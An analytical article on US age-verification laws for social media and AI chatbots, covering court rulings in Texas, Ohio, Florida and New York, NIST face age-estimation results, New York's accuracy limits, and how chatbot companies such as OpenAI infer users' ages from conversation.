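An earlier Texas law, HB 18, requires social media companies to ask users' ages when they open accounts. The companies must then keep users they know to be minors from content that "promotes, glorifies, or facilitates" suicide, eating disorders, substance abuse, bullying or sexual exploitation. The law also requires proof of age on any site where more than a third of the material is obscene for everyone or for minors. The trial judge blocked the filtering duty, the proof-of-age requirement and two rules about advertising to minors, but let Texas keep requiring companies to ask users' ages.

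On 24 July 2026 the Fifth Circuit kept the filtering duty blocked because of Section 230, not the First Amendment. Judge Dana Douglas's opinion for the court in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026) held that the duty conflicts with Section 230 because it would make companies liable for failing to remove other people's posts. Age checks are different because, as the court had put it in an earlier case, "publishers do not filter audiences; they filter content". The challengers conceded that the earlier *Paxton* decision had settled the dispute over the proof-of-age requirement.

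A state in the Fifth Circuit can therefore require social media companies to find out which users are minors, but it has much less power to control which posts those minors see. Section 230 is unlikely to protect chatbot companies in the same way.

### New York's feed law

New York's chatbot law takes its age-check methods from the state's SAFE for Kids Act, which bars platforms from giving a user an algorithmic feed unless they have used a permitted method to determine that the user is not a minor, or have a parent's consent. California's SB 976 works in much the same way, and the rulings on it suggest how courts would treat a challenge to the SAFE for Kids Act.

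In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit left most of SB 976 in place. It held that the challenge to the age-check provisions came too early, since they do not take effect until 2027. It also held that NetChoice could not litigate on its members' behalf whether their feeds are expressive, because the answer depends on how each company's algorithm works. Meta, YouTube and TikTok then sued for themselves, and Judge Davila ruled against them in August 2026.

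New York can make the same arguments for its feed law. A minor who loses the algorithmic feed can still search for any post and follow any account, so the law restricts a way of delivering speech more than the speech itself. But a ruling for the state on that basis would not settle whether it may require the same age checks for chatbots. A check before a feed burdens little speech if the feed is not expression, while a check that determines whether a chatbot's replies may include opinions affects the words themselves.

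### When is a law content-based?

Much of the disagreement over the level of scrutiny comes from how legislators drafted their laws. Ohio gave its attorney general 11 factors for deciding whether a site attracts children, including subject matter, music and celebrities who appeal to the young. It also exempted sites where users only comment on articles from "established and widely recognized" news outlets. Clay and Ritz both held that the law is content-based because applying these provisions requires looking at what a site publishes.

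Florida avoided this problem by defining platforms by their features and usage figures. The two laws have much the same purpose and much the same effect on a 15-year-old without a parent's consent, yet judges applied intermediate scrutiny to Florida's law and strict scrutiny to the other. A legislature that wants the easier test can define platforms as Florida did, as long as it doesn't add exemptions for content it favors.

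Opponents reply that a law restricting entire platforms burdens protected speech no matter how it defines those platforms. They are right, which is why courts do not use rational-basis review. But broad coverage alone does not trigger strict scrutiny, so a Florida-style law will usually face intermediate scrutiny.

### Who may speak for minors?

Third-party standing is the exception that let Character Technologies assert its users' rights in *Garcia*. Normally, the litigant must have suffered an injury and have a close relationship with the person whose rights it asserts, and that person must face some obstacle to suing. Courts apply these conditions more loosely in free speech cases. The exception matters because a platform's own right to choose what it displays is weaker and more disputed than a teenager's right to read and post.

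Clay and Batchelder refused to let NetChoice assert the rights of Ohio's children because its members profit from keeping children online. Clay cited an estimate that six platforms earn about $11 billion a year from advertising to American minors. He doubted that a well-informed child would necessarily reject the law's protection. Batchelder called the law a consumer protection measure, and consumers and sellers often have opposing interests in such laws.

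Judge Kevin Ritz answered that the profit motive makes the companies effective advocates for minors' access. His main authority was *Craig v. Boren*, the beer case that Judge Conway relied on in *Garcia*, in which the vendor also made money from a product that could harm young men. Ritz's argument is stronger, because the close relationship has to concern the right at stake, and both NetChoice's members and a teenager who wants an account oppose the state's restriction. The teenager's other interests, such as a fair contract, may well conflict with the companies', but a court can weigh those when it decides whether the law is justified.

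Batchelder also thought that minors could sue for themselves, and pointed to students in Texas who had done so by challenging HB 18. Five weeks later the Fifth Circuit held that they had no standing on three of the four provisions before it, because the law regulated platforms and not them. A 16-year-old feared that filters would block his debate research on marijuana, and a man who posts about living with bipolar disorder feared losing his young audience. Douglas found it too speculative that any platform would block their particular material. A YouTube executive had said the company "may need" to err on the side of removing too much, but Douglas wanted evidence of what it would probably do.

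Together, the two rulings could leave nobody able to raise minors' rights before a law takes effect. NetChoice says the Sixth Circuit's ruling conflicts with those of other appeals courts on this point, and the Fifth Circuit did let NetChoice rely on users' rights at an earlier stage of the Mississippi case. Such conflicts are one of the main reasons the Supreme Court takes cases.

A chatbot company might be able to sue on behalf of adults who face an age check, even in a court that would not let it sue on behalf of children. The trial judge in the HB 18 case reasoned that a demand for personal information injures users directly, though Douglas did not need to decide whether that was right. Batchelder accepted that booksellers had been able to sue on behalf of adult customers who would be reluctant to enter an adults-only section.

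### How much proof of harm?

Clay thought Ohio's evidence was stronger than the video game studies the Supreme Court rejected in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*. He relied on a 2023 advisory from the US Surgeon General and research linking social media to depression and body dysmorphia. He asked only whether the link was "neither novel nor implausible", which seems an easier test than the one in *Brown*.

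Batchelder cited several studies. One study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15 found that those who spent over three hours a day on social media had twice the risk of poor mental health, after adjusting for their mental health at the start. Another used Facebook's staggered arrival at different colleges as a natural experiment and found that depression rose 9% from its baseline and anxiety 12%. In a randomised trial, people who gave up a platform for four weeks felt better, with an improvement about 25 to 40% as large as that from psychological treatments such as self-help therapy.

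Studies using the last two designs can show causation, but their participants were college students and adults, whereas Ohio's law protects children under 16. The Surgeon General's advisory acknowledges that most of the research is correlational, and Batchelder quoted another paper that described the links with well-being as small or negligible. She added that the platforms had withheld much of the data that could settle the question from researchers.

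Ritz did not dispute that social media harms minors. He pointed out that the Court in *Brown* had treated violent games as a serious social problem but still struck down the law restricting them, because it was badly matched to the problem. Better studies would not have saved Ohio's law under his approach, but they matter a good deal under Clay's. There, a state defending a chatbot law would have less evidence to offer, since research on children and chatbots is newer and so far consists largely of surveys.

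### Is parental consent a gentler measure?

Asking for a parent's permission is less drastic than banning children outright, and Clay treated it as a modest step. He thought the harm comes from children using these services unsupervised, so involving a parent directly reduces it. He rejected the alternative of teaching parents about existing controls because parents may not know which platforms their children use.

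Ritz compared the consent requirement with alternatives open to Ohio, such as banning particular contract terms that exploit minors. He could not see how the law would prevent lost sleep or bullying, because a parent consents only once and the child may then scroll all night without further supervision. He also doubted that the law reliably involves parents, since one permitted way to consent is to call a toll-free number, and the company cannot know whether the caller is the child's parent.

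Tighter verification would fix that weakness, but a company would have to collect documents about two people instead of one to confirm a parent's identity and relationship to the child. Some parents would also refuse for reasons unrelated to the service.

Parental controls avoid both problems because they operate only when a parent chooses to use them. The trial judges who blocked these laws generally regarded such tools as the less restrictive alternative. As Clay noted, though, they do nothing for children with inattentive parents. But a consent requirement may shut those children out, since nobody will fill in the form.

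## How accurate are age checks, and how accurate must they be?

The burden an age check places on adults depends partly on how many it wrongly turns away, which the Supreme Court did not consider in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. Age checks wrongly reject from about one in ten to nearly all of the youngest adults, depending on the method and how strictly the operator sets it. The share of minors who get through also varies widely. New York has set numerical limits on that share, and from January 2027 they will apply to chatbots as well as social media.

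### Why the pass mark is above 18

Software that estimates age from a photograph of a face first calculates a probability for each age. It then reports a single age, which in many systems is the most probable one. Suppose it calculates a 22% chance that a user is 18, an 18% chance each for 17 and 19, and smaller chances for other ages. The system reports 18 and the user passes, although the probabilities for ages under 18 add up to 33%.

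Mistakes of this kind are common near the age limit. For the Knight-Georgetown Institute, Rescorla and Cooper (2025) commented on New York's draft rules in *New York Office of the Attorney General's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE)*. They point out that even the best algorithms in US government tests had a more than 25% chance of estimating a 17-year-old's age as 18 or over. They think operators should treat estimates close to the limit as inconclusive.

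Operators usually allow for errors in age estimates by setting the pass mark above the legal limit. For a limit of 18, they commonly choose a pass mark of 25 and send anyone who appears younger to another check, much as shops ask customers who look under 25 for identification.

The right amount of padding also depends on who uses the service. A person who looks 18 is more likely to be a minor on a homework app than on a mortgage site, so the same software with the same pass mark will let through more minors on the homework app. Tests can also make a system look better than it is if they include many 14-year-olds, because software rarely mistakes a 14-year-old for an adult but often mistakes a 17-year-old for one.

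### What the government tests found

The best public evidence on estimating age from faces comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory. Any developer can submit an algorithm for free, and NIST runs it on photographs of people whose ages it knows. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* and update them as new algorithms arrive. Their August 2025 edition covers 33 algorithms from 20 developers. The roughly 11 million photographs come from visa applications made in Mexico, police mugshots, border crossings and interviews at immigration offices.

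The main measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average gap in years between the estimated age and the true one. On nearly 112,000 immigration-office photographs of people aged 18 to 24, it ranged from 2.2 years for the best algorithm to 5.9 for the worst. On a separate set of visa photographs, the lowest mean error fell from 4.3 years in NIST's 2014 tests to 3.1 by 2024.

The mean error is a poor guide to how well an age check works because it treats guesses that are too low and too high alike. Software that estimates everyone's age two years too high has the same mean error as software that estimates it two years too low, but lets more minors through. Hanaoka and colleagues therefore also report the share of people of each age whom the software estimates to be 25 or over. Among 17-year-olds, that share ranged from 1.9% for an algorithm by the French company Idemia to 52% for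 one by a small Chinese developer, and about half of the algorithms passed fewer than 8%. When the researchers raised the threshold to 28, the best algorithm passed 0.5% of 17-year-olds and the worst passed 26%.

The table shows the burden these pass marks place on adults with the newest algorithms in that edition from Idemia and from Yoti, a British company that supplies many age checks. All the figures come from immigration-office photographs.

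| | Idemia, pass mark 25 | Idemia, pass mark 28 | Yoti, pass mark 25 | Yoti, pass mark 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17-year-olds passed | 1.9% | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.9% |
| 18-year-olds refused | 97% | 99% | 91% | 98% |
| 20-year-olds refused | 90% | 97% | 76% | 93% |
| All adults aged 18 to 71 refused | 14% | 19% | 9% | 15% |

A face check with a pass mark of 25 almost always refuses an 18-year-old. It quickly admits people who are clearly older, and everyone else has to prove their age another way.

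Most of these refusals of adults come from the padding itself. With a pass mark of 25, even software that never made a mistake would refuse everyone aged 18 to 24. Those seven ages are 13% of the 54 from 18 to 71, almost the same as Idemia's 14%. Better software helps adults only if operators then lower the pass mark.

### From the laboratory to the phone

The immigration-office photographs are easy to assess because the subject faces the camera without glasses, in even light and against a plain background. Selfies taken in a bedroom are probably closer to NIST's border photographs, which officers take in a hurry with cheap webcams. At a pass mark of 25, Yoti's 2024 algorithm passed 6.3% of girls aged 14 to 17 on the office photographs and 19.6% on the border ones. For boys the share rose from 0.9% to 6.7%. Idemia's 2024 algorithm did only slightly worse on the border photographs, with the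 share for girls rising from 1.2% to 1.5%.

Estimates for the same person also change from one picture to the next. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the algorithms on each frame of a 60-second phone video of one of the researchers. The estimated age varied even while he sat nearly still, varied more when he talked, smiled or frowned, and tended to be higher while he wore thick-rimmed glasses. An operator who allows several selfies therefore gives a 17-year-old several chances at a high estimate.

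Some errors do not average out over repeated attempts. The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself every day since 2000, and NIST bought nearly 2,000 of the pictures. The first six algorithms it tested almost never underestimated his age, and on average they overestimated it by about five years. The researchers could not explain why. Some people look old or young for their age, and an adult whose age the software consistently estimates as 16 is unlikely to pass by taking another selfie.

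NIST tests the software on stored pictures, so its results leave out live sessions, in which the software can ask for a better photograph. The tests also do not cover make-up or disguises. Lueks and colleagues explain that European Union guidelines treat performance in everyday use as a separate criterion, called reliability. There is little evidence on reliability so far. Ma and colleagues found that only 25 of the 85 publications they reviewed raised accuracy, error or fairness, while 52 dealt with rights and access.

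Newer algorithms are doing better. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that in February 2026 an algorithm from the American company ROC had the lowest mean error yet for women born in South Asia, 2.5 years. Three months later, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, the German company Dermalog had the lowest false accept rate at a pass mark of 25, 1.7%, give or take one percentage point. That rate is hard to compare with the earlier figures because the article does not give the ages it covers.

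### Sex and place of birth

NIST's figures are worse for some groups than others. Most algorithms wrongly pass more girls than boys. Among 17-year-olds born in East Asia, Yoti's newest algorithm in the August 2025 edition passed 12% of girls and 2% of boys at a pass mark of 25.

NIST does not report results by skin tone. Researchers often use the Fitzpatrick scale for this, but dermatologists devised it to describe how skin reacts to the sun, and nobody can reliably determine a person's type from a photograph without knowing the lighting and the camera. Hanaoka and colleagues add that skin tone is only one of many features that might affect an estimate, along with the shape of the jaw or cheekbones. Instead, they use region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, dividing 34 countries into six regions. They leave out countries with high immigration from other continents, including the United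 States, so there are no separate results for black or Asian Americans.

The gaps between regions can be large. An algorithm from the Slovak company Innovatrics passed about 5% of 17-year-olds on average, but 22% of girls born in West Africa and none of the boys born in Eastern Europe. The pattern varies by product. An earlier Dermalog algorithm did worst with Eastern European girls, passing 31% of them compared with 11% of girls born in East Africa.

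Software that overestimates a group's age makes it easier for that group's adults to pass. The Innovatrics algorithm passed 25% of 18-year-old women born in West Africa, compared with about 1% of 18-year-old men born in East Asia. Children in the first group are therefore less protected, and young adults in the second have more trouble passing. When New York was drafting its rules, the NYC Health Department (2025) called the general design promising but was concerned about large differences in false accepts by sex, ethnicity, actual age and image quality. The limits New York adopted vary only by age, so a product can meet them on average while failing badly for one group.

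### Young adults whom each method refuses

New York's proposal mainly discussed three methods, one of which is checking faces. Rescorla and Cooper gathered figures on how often each method fails adults under 30.

| Method and source | Adults wrongly refused |
|---|---|
| Face: Yoti, in Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial | 53% at age 18; 50% at 19; 32% at 20; 11% at 21; none at 22 or over |
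| Email address: a white paper by the company Verifymy | Aged 18 to 24: 11% of men, 18% of women. Aged 25 to 29: 25% of men, 23% of women |
| Photo ID: the 2020 American National Election Studies survey | 15% have none at 18 or 19; 4% at 20 to 24; 5% at 25 to 29 |

The Australian figures do not show that the software was more accurate, even though they look much better than NIST's. Nobody aged 22 or over failed, so the pass mark was evidently well below 25. The 53% therefore means little without the matching figure for 17-year-olds, which Rescorla and Cooper do not give.

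Email checks fail for a different reason, which is missing information. The company searches commercial or government records for signs that the address belongs to an adult, and it gets no answer when a person has left too few traces. Failures don't fall with age as they do for face checks. In figures from Verifymy, which sells the check, people in their late twenties fail more often than those just out of school. Raising the age threshold to add a safety margin cannot fix this.

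The identity document figures of 4 to 15% include only people who have no valid government photo ID. The true failure rate must be higher, because the software also rejects some documents when the picture is blurred or the selfie does not match, and some people who have a passport will not send it to a chatbot company.

A company's claimed success rate may measure something other than accuracy. Rescorla and Cooper warn that some operators could count a check as successful whenever the system returns any estimate. By that definition, a check that estimates an 18-year-old's age as 15 would be a success.

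### New York's limits

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, issued the final rules for the SAFE for Kids Act on 28 July 2026, and they take effect on 25 January 2027. The state's chatbot law relies on the same age-check methods but takes effect on 1 January, so for the first 24 days chatbot companies should be able to use any reasonable method that satisfies the chatbot law's own conditions.

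The rules limit how often a method may pass a minor as an adult. According to Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect*, the maximum is 0.1% for children up to age 7, 1% for ages 8 to 13, 2% for ages 14 and 15, 8% for age 16 and 15% for age 17. James had proposed the same figures the year before. Numerical limits like these are unusual. British law, for example, requires "highly effective" age assurance for pornography but sets no numerical standard.

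The limit is loosest at 17 because the methods are weakest at that age. A 1% limit there would in practice have ruled out most face checks, and Andy Lulham of Verifymy praised the looser figures for 16- and 17-year-olds as pragmatic. Those figures are broadly in line with the gap in compliance that the Supreme Court tolerated for violent video games in *Brown*.

NIST's results show roughly how demanding the limits are. In the August 2025 edition, 26 of the 33 algorithms kept within 15% for 17-year-olds at a pass mark of 25. Only 15 of them also met the limits for ages 14 to 16, counting 14- and 15-year-olds equally. The 2% limit for 14- and 15-year-olds was the hardest to meet. The tests used good photographs, and fewer products would qualify on selfies.

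Face estimation software can meet the limits only if its pass mark is set above 18. The system in the earlier example, whose estimates are right on average with a standard deviation of three years, would need a pass mark of about 20.75 to meet the limit for every age band. It would then refuse 82% of 18-year-olds, 47% of 21-year-olds and 8% of 25-year-olds. The rules do not mention a higher pass mark, but a company using face estimation has to adopt one.

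### Testing and certification

An accredited outside body must test and certify each age-check method every year, according to ZwillGen's *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026). Companies must keep the results for at least ten years. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, adds that they must also keep monthly counts for each method, such as how many users tried it and how many it identified successfully. At least one method, and at least one way to appeal, must not require government identification.

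Ma and colleagues found that researchers seldom discuss who is responsible when a check wrongly excludes someone or what that person can do about it. The right of appeal fills that gap, but it helps an adult who has no ID only if the second method works better for them than the first.

NetChoice's *New York's Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime* argues that annual testing will burden small services most. It also notes that the attorney general's announcement quoted praise from Yoti, the trade association for age-check companies and the Age Check Certification Scheme, all of which stand to earn money from the rules. NetChoice has interests of its own, but the point is reasonable. The Scheme also wrote the Australian test report on Yoti's software, which does not make the results wrong but is a good reason to let outsiders check them. Rescorla and Cooper had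 asked New York to publish the full certification reports, but the law firms' summaries mention only a duty to keep them. NIST's independent comparison covers face checks but not email checks.

A certified method must also detect at least 98% of attempts to trick it. Rescorla and Cooper argue that this number means little without a fixed list of tricks. Suppose nine out of ten attempts in a test use a printed photograph, which the system always catches, and the rest use a method that it catches 80% of the time. The system scores 98% and passes. If the two kinds of attempt were equally common, it would score 90% and fail. They would prefer testers to describe how well a system resists each kind of attack. They also worry that a single figure for all tricks would push companies toward intrusive countermeasures, such as collecting precise locations to catch people who use software to hide where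 they are.

### Nothing limits false rejects

New York sets no limit on how often a check may wrongly treat adults as minors. Certifiers have to measure that rate, but neither law firm mentions a maximum.

The proposed rules include a "total accuracy minimum", but it does not limit how many adults are wrongly classified as minors. At least one method that a company offered had to keep its false accepts and inconclusive results, added together, within the limits for each age. The attorney general's office wanted "virtually all" users to be able to complete that method successfully. Rescorla and Cooper reply that a user can complete a check and still get the wrong result. For example, software that classified every user as a minor would have no false accepts or inconclusive results, so it would stay within the limits while refusing every adult in New York.

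The attorney general's office argued in its proposal that companies already want as many people as possible to prove they are adults, so the state need not require it. Rescorla and Cooper think this overlooks the cost of running several methods and helping users through them. A company may decide that the last few percent of adults are not worth the expense.

The office's argument has some force for social media, because a platform that withholds its algorithmic feed from an adult loses viewing time and so advertising revenue. The argument is weaker for chatbots, because under Article 48 an adult who fails the check can still use the chatbot without the 12 restricted features, and may well keep paying the same subscription. Some companies would lose customers by removing companionship or long-term memory. Others may prefer to give the safer version to users whose age is in doubt, since passing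 a minor can cost up to $25,000 per violation and refusing an adult carries no penalty.

Rescorla and Cooper proposed replacing the total accuracy minimum with a "collective maximum failure rate", a limit on the share of adults who cannot prove their age by any of the methods offered. They also wanted an estimate between 18 and the padded pass mark to count as inconclusive, so that operators could not record a refused 19-year-old as a successful result. They did not suggest a number for the limit, because there is too little evidence from real use to support one. The final rules kept the total accuracy minimum.

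### Several checks in a row

Rescorla and Cooper support fallback sequences. They argue that only an identity document can show for certain that someone is under 18, so a user who fails a face scan or email check should be able to try another method.

In the figures above, the face check refuses 53% of 18-year-olds, the email check refuses 18% (the figure for women aged 18 to 24), and 15% have no ID. If these failures were independent, the figures suggest that about 1.4% of 18-year-olds (0.53 × 0.18 × 0.15) would fail all three checks. Roughly four million Americans turn 18 each year, so that would be nearly 60,000 people.

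But the failures are not independent. An 18-year-old who has never driven, borrowed money or paid a household bill is more likely than others to have no ID and to have an email address that appears in few records. If the email check fails half of the people without ID instead of 18%, the share who fail all three checks is 0.53 × 0.5 × 0.15, or about 4%. In the worst case, everyone without ID also fails the other two checks, and the share is 15%. The separate failure rates are not enough to calculate the real figure, because it depends on how many of the same people fail each check.

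The face scan makes little difference here. If the operator raised the pass mark until the software refused every 18-year-old, the independent estimate would rise only from 1.4% to 2.7%. Whether the person will show a document matters more. An 18-year-old who has a passport but will not upload it has only the face and email checks left, and would fail both 9.5% of the time. New York requires a method that does not use government ID, but this does not guarantee that such people will pass.

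A sequence of checks also gives each minor more attempts. Suppose a 17-year-old can try two methods, each of which wrongly passes 15% of 17-year-olds, as the rules allow. If the errors are independent, the chance of being refused by both is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, so the chance of getting through is about 28%. The table gives the same calculation for each age group.

| Age of user | Limit for one method | Passed by at least one of two | Passed by at least one of three |
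|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 8 to 13 | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| 14 and 15 | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 16 | 8% | 15% | 22% |
| 17 | 15% | 28% | 39% |

A company using two methods could pass 16-year-olds at the rate New York allows for 17-year-olds, even though each method complied with the law.

Independence is a more reasonable assumption here than it was for adults without ID. A 17-year-old passes a face check by looking old and an email check by having an address with an adult's history, and these have little to do with each other. The combined rate could range from 15%, if exactly the same teenagers passed both checks, to 30%, if entirely different teenagers passed each one. For a sequence that ends with an identity document, the actual rate should be lower than the table suggests, because a 17-year-old's own document shows their true age. Many minors will also give up after one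 refusal, though those who most want the adult version are the least likely to.

Rescorla and Cooper's proposal would not solve this problem, because it would cap false rejects for the whole sequence but still cap false accepts for each method separately. A company that was refusing too many adults could comply by adding a third or fourth method, and each addition would let more minors through.

A consistent rule would limit both errors for the whole sequence. Certifiers would have to put the same group of people of known age through every step, because multiplying the error rates of the individual methods does not give either total. New York's monthly records will show how many users drop out at each stage, but not how many of them were adults, because companies run the checks on users whose ages they don't know.

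## Can a chatbot work out a user's age from the conversation?

A chatbot company can estimate a user's age from what the user reveals in conversation, without asking for a face scan or an identity document. Someone who mentions a locker combination and a mother who won't drive her to practice is probably a teenager. Several companies now estimate age this way. OpenAI, which runs the largest such system, has not published its error rates, but outside evidence suggests that the system misses some minors and restricts some adults.

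### From messages to a restricted mode

Software combines signals from the account and the conversation into a score, which is roughly the probability that the user is under 18. Account signals include the age the user stated, how long the account has existed and the hours it is active. Conversation signals include references to school, homework or parents' rules. The company chooses a threshold and moves any account that scores above it into a restricted mode. An adult placed in this mode can appeal, usually with a selfie or an identity document.

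Most signals are weak on their own. A question about the Pythagorean theorem at four in the afternoon could come from a 14-year-old, a parent or a teacher. The software also has to work out whom each clue describes, since "my daughter forgot her locker combination" points to an adult user. Several clues that agree are much stronger evidence than one, so the estimate should improve as the conversation grows. New accounts are hard to judge, and logged-out users are harder still. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists logged-out teenagers among the users OpenAI may or may not be detecting.

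A user takes a face scan once, but age-inference software can recalculate a score every week. Even if it did so only monthly and wrongly flagged 1% of adults each time, about 11% of adults would be put in the restricted mode at least once in a year if the errors were independent. They are unlikely to be independent, because the same habits produce similar scores, but the yearly figure would still exceed 1% unless exactly the same adults were flagged every time.

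### OpenAI's age prediction

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction to ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) listed the user's stated age and the account's age and activity as signals, but not conversation topics, which the company's help page now lists. OpenAI does not explain how much weight it gives each signal.

The company says it defaults to "a safer experience" when it lacks confidence or information about someone's age. In practice, a stated adult age seems to be enough to avoid this restricted mode at first. Read literally, the policy would restrict every new adult, which evidently doesn't happen.

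Since 18 August 2026 the restricted mode has been called ChatGPT for Teens. It covers anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 and anyone the system estimates to be under 18 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). OpenAI expected to finish the worldwide rollout within two weeks (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). The mode limits graphic violence, content that promotes extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. In this mode, ChatGPT is also not supposed to use romantic language or imply that it has feelings. An adult placed in the mode by mistake can still ask about tax or history, but may be unable to use it to write a violent scene for a novel.

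OpenAI does not show advertisements to accounts it predicts are under 18, so it loses some revenue whenever it mistakes an adult on an ad-supported plan for a teenager. This gives it a reason to limit such mistakes. New York's attorney general made a similar argument about social media companies.

OpenAI uses Persona for appeals, which may require a live selfie, a government document or both, depending on the country. Adults can appeal at any time if an updated prediction has moved them out of the adult version, and a successful appeal ends age prediction for that account. Whether other users can appeal depends on their account, and a fault in the mobile app was recently showing the option to people who could not use it.

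The adults most likely to need an appeal are also the most likely to fail a selfie check. A 19-year-old student who asks for help with essays late at night resembles a 17-year-old on nearly every signal OpenAI names, and face checks that add a safety margin to the age threshold refuse most 19-year-olds. The student may then be asked for a driving licence, even though the method was supposed to require no documents.

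### How many minors does it miss?

The only figure for the errors of OpenAI's age-prediction system comes from press reports. In March 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the system had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. With about 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be 12 million minors. This mattered because OpenAI was planning an "Adult Mode" that would allow erotic chats. It postponed the launch indefinitely that month, partly because of internal concerns and technical problems.

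A 12% false accept rate would probably be too high for New York. The state's limits range from 1% at age 13 to 15% at age 17, and they average 5.6% if each age has the same number of users. A system that mistook 12% of minors for adults could comply only if well over half of the minors using it were 17. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI may have improved the system since then and could use a different method in New York.

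The 12% is also hard to judge without the corresponding rate for adults. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media complained that OpenAI had not published its false-positive or false-negative rate.

Torney's organisation, Common Sense Media, then ran its own test for *ChatGPT for Teens*. Testers opened several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and wrote as young adolescents. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They discussed starting puberty, summer camps, middle-school homework and needing their parents to drive them places, and they also said they were 13. ChatGPT's replies sometimes gave the user's age correctly, but none of the accounts moved into the teenage version.

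If the system caught 88% of minors within a week, and each account were an independent trial, it would miss three in a row only about twice in a thousand attempts. So either the system needs longer than a week, or it misses more minors than the press figure suggests, or the test accounts did not resemble real children's accounts. The last is possible because the testers were imitating children, sent far more messages than most 13-year-olds would, and all worked from the San Francisco Bay Area. But recognizing a plainly stated age should not require much inference. The simplest explanation is that the part of the system that produces replies is poorly connected to the part that sets the account's age category.

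That gap could matter under New York's chatbot law, which requires an operator to withdraw the restricted features once it actually knows that a user is a minor. If a chatbot's reply mentions that the user is 13, the information is on the company's computers, but perhaps none of its employees have seen it. It is unclear whether a court would count that as actual knowledge.

Colorado's privacy law uses a broader standard that also covers companies that "willfully disregard" a user's being under 18. Georgetown Law's *Willful Disregard Knowledge Standard CPA* (2025) examined what Roblox, TikTok and Character.AI could already tell about users' ages, and found relevant information in sign-up forms and the data the apps transmit, among other places. Under the Colorado standard, a company with that information, or with a chat in which the user states an age, would have trouble arguing that it had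 no reason to suspect the user was under 18.

### Adults in the teenage version

Adults began to complain soon after the rollout. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes paying subscribers who were put in the teenage version, and suggests that new accounts, late-night use or an interest in teenage topics might be the cause. Several objected more to being asked for a selfie to correct the mistake than to the mistake itself. One Reddit user called the system a "Great way to force people to upload selfies", and another threatened to cancel rather than send one.

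Character.AI had the same problem in November 2025, as it prepared to end open-ended chats for minors. PiunikaWeb reported that the service had flagged some adults as minors and given them no way to verify their age with an ID. The company told them to submit a support ticket. At first, its verification process was available only to some users in the United States.

These reports show that the errors happen, but not how often. They also overrepresent adults placed in the teenage version, because those adults have a reason to complain, while a 15-year-old in the adult version has a reason to keep quiet. A company that counted successful appeals would underestimate its false reject rate, because some adults will put up with the restrictions or leave instead of appealing.

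### What other companies do

Character.AI restricts users it predicts are minors more heavily than OpenAI does. Before its ban on open-ended chats for users under 18 took full effect on 25 November, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to reduce that limit, Fortune (2025) reported. Minors could still make videos and stories with the characters. During this period the company judged users' ages by the type of character they chose to talk to, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. Few other services have this signal, but it measures taste, and many adults like characters from school dramas and cartoons.

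Anthropic does not allow anyone under 18 to use its chatbot, Claude. It announced in December 2025 that its software flags users who say in a conversation that they are minors, and that it disables their accounts once it has confirmed this. It said it was also developing a way to detect subtler signs. Meta said in January 2026 that it would suspend access to its AI characters for teenagers, including users who claimed to be adults but whom its age-prediction software suspected of being teenagers. Google began estimating American users' ages in 2025 from activity such as their searches and the kinds of YouTube video they watch. A company with that much data from other products depends less on what someone types to a chatbot.

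### Why so many flagged users are adults

Even a fairly accurate system will wrongly flag many adults as minors if most of its users are adults. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, 10% of them minors, and its software flags 90% of the minors and 5% of the adults. It would flag 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so a third of the flagged users would be adults.

The proportion depends heavily on the share of users who are minors. The next table changes only that share, keeping the same software and one million users.

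| Share of users who are minors | Minors flagged | Adults flagged | Adults among flagged users | Minors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18,000 | 49,000 | 73% | 2,000 |
| 5% | 45,000 | 47,500 | 51% | 5,000 |
| 10% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 33% | 10,000 |
| 20% | 180,000 | 40,000 | 18% | 20,000 |
| 50% | 450,000 | 25,000 | 5% | 50,000 |

When a chatbot flags a user as a minor, the flag is nearly always right on a homework service where half the users are children, but usually wrong on an office assistant where 2% are. Companies therefore can't assume that an accuracy figure from one product applies to another. The share of a vendor's flags that were correct is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know the share of minors in the test.

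The 10% in the example is realistic. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Character.AI's ban would affect about 10% of its 20 million users. Common Sense Media puts ChatGPT's weekly users at over 1 billion, so 100 million minors would also be about 10%. The 90% and 5% are only assumptions, but at ChatGPT's size, even a 1% false reject rate would put 9 million of 900 million adults in the teenage version.

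Repeating the prediction makes adults a larger share of the users flagged. After the first round in the example, 865,000 users remain unflagged, and only 10,000 of them are minors. If a second round used fresh evidence and had the same error rates, it would flag 9,000 of those minors and 42,750 adults. Adults would then make up 83% of the newly flagged users, and they would have to prove their age.

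A company can raise the threshold instead. If that lowered the share of adults wrongly flagged from 5% to 1% and the share of minors caught from 90% to 70%, adults would make up 11% of flagged users in the first round, but missed minors would triple to 30,000. Which setting is better depends on what the restricted mode takes away from adults and what the adult version exposes minors to.

### An experiment with 8,328 dialogues

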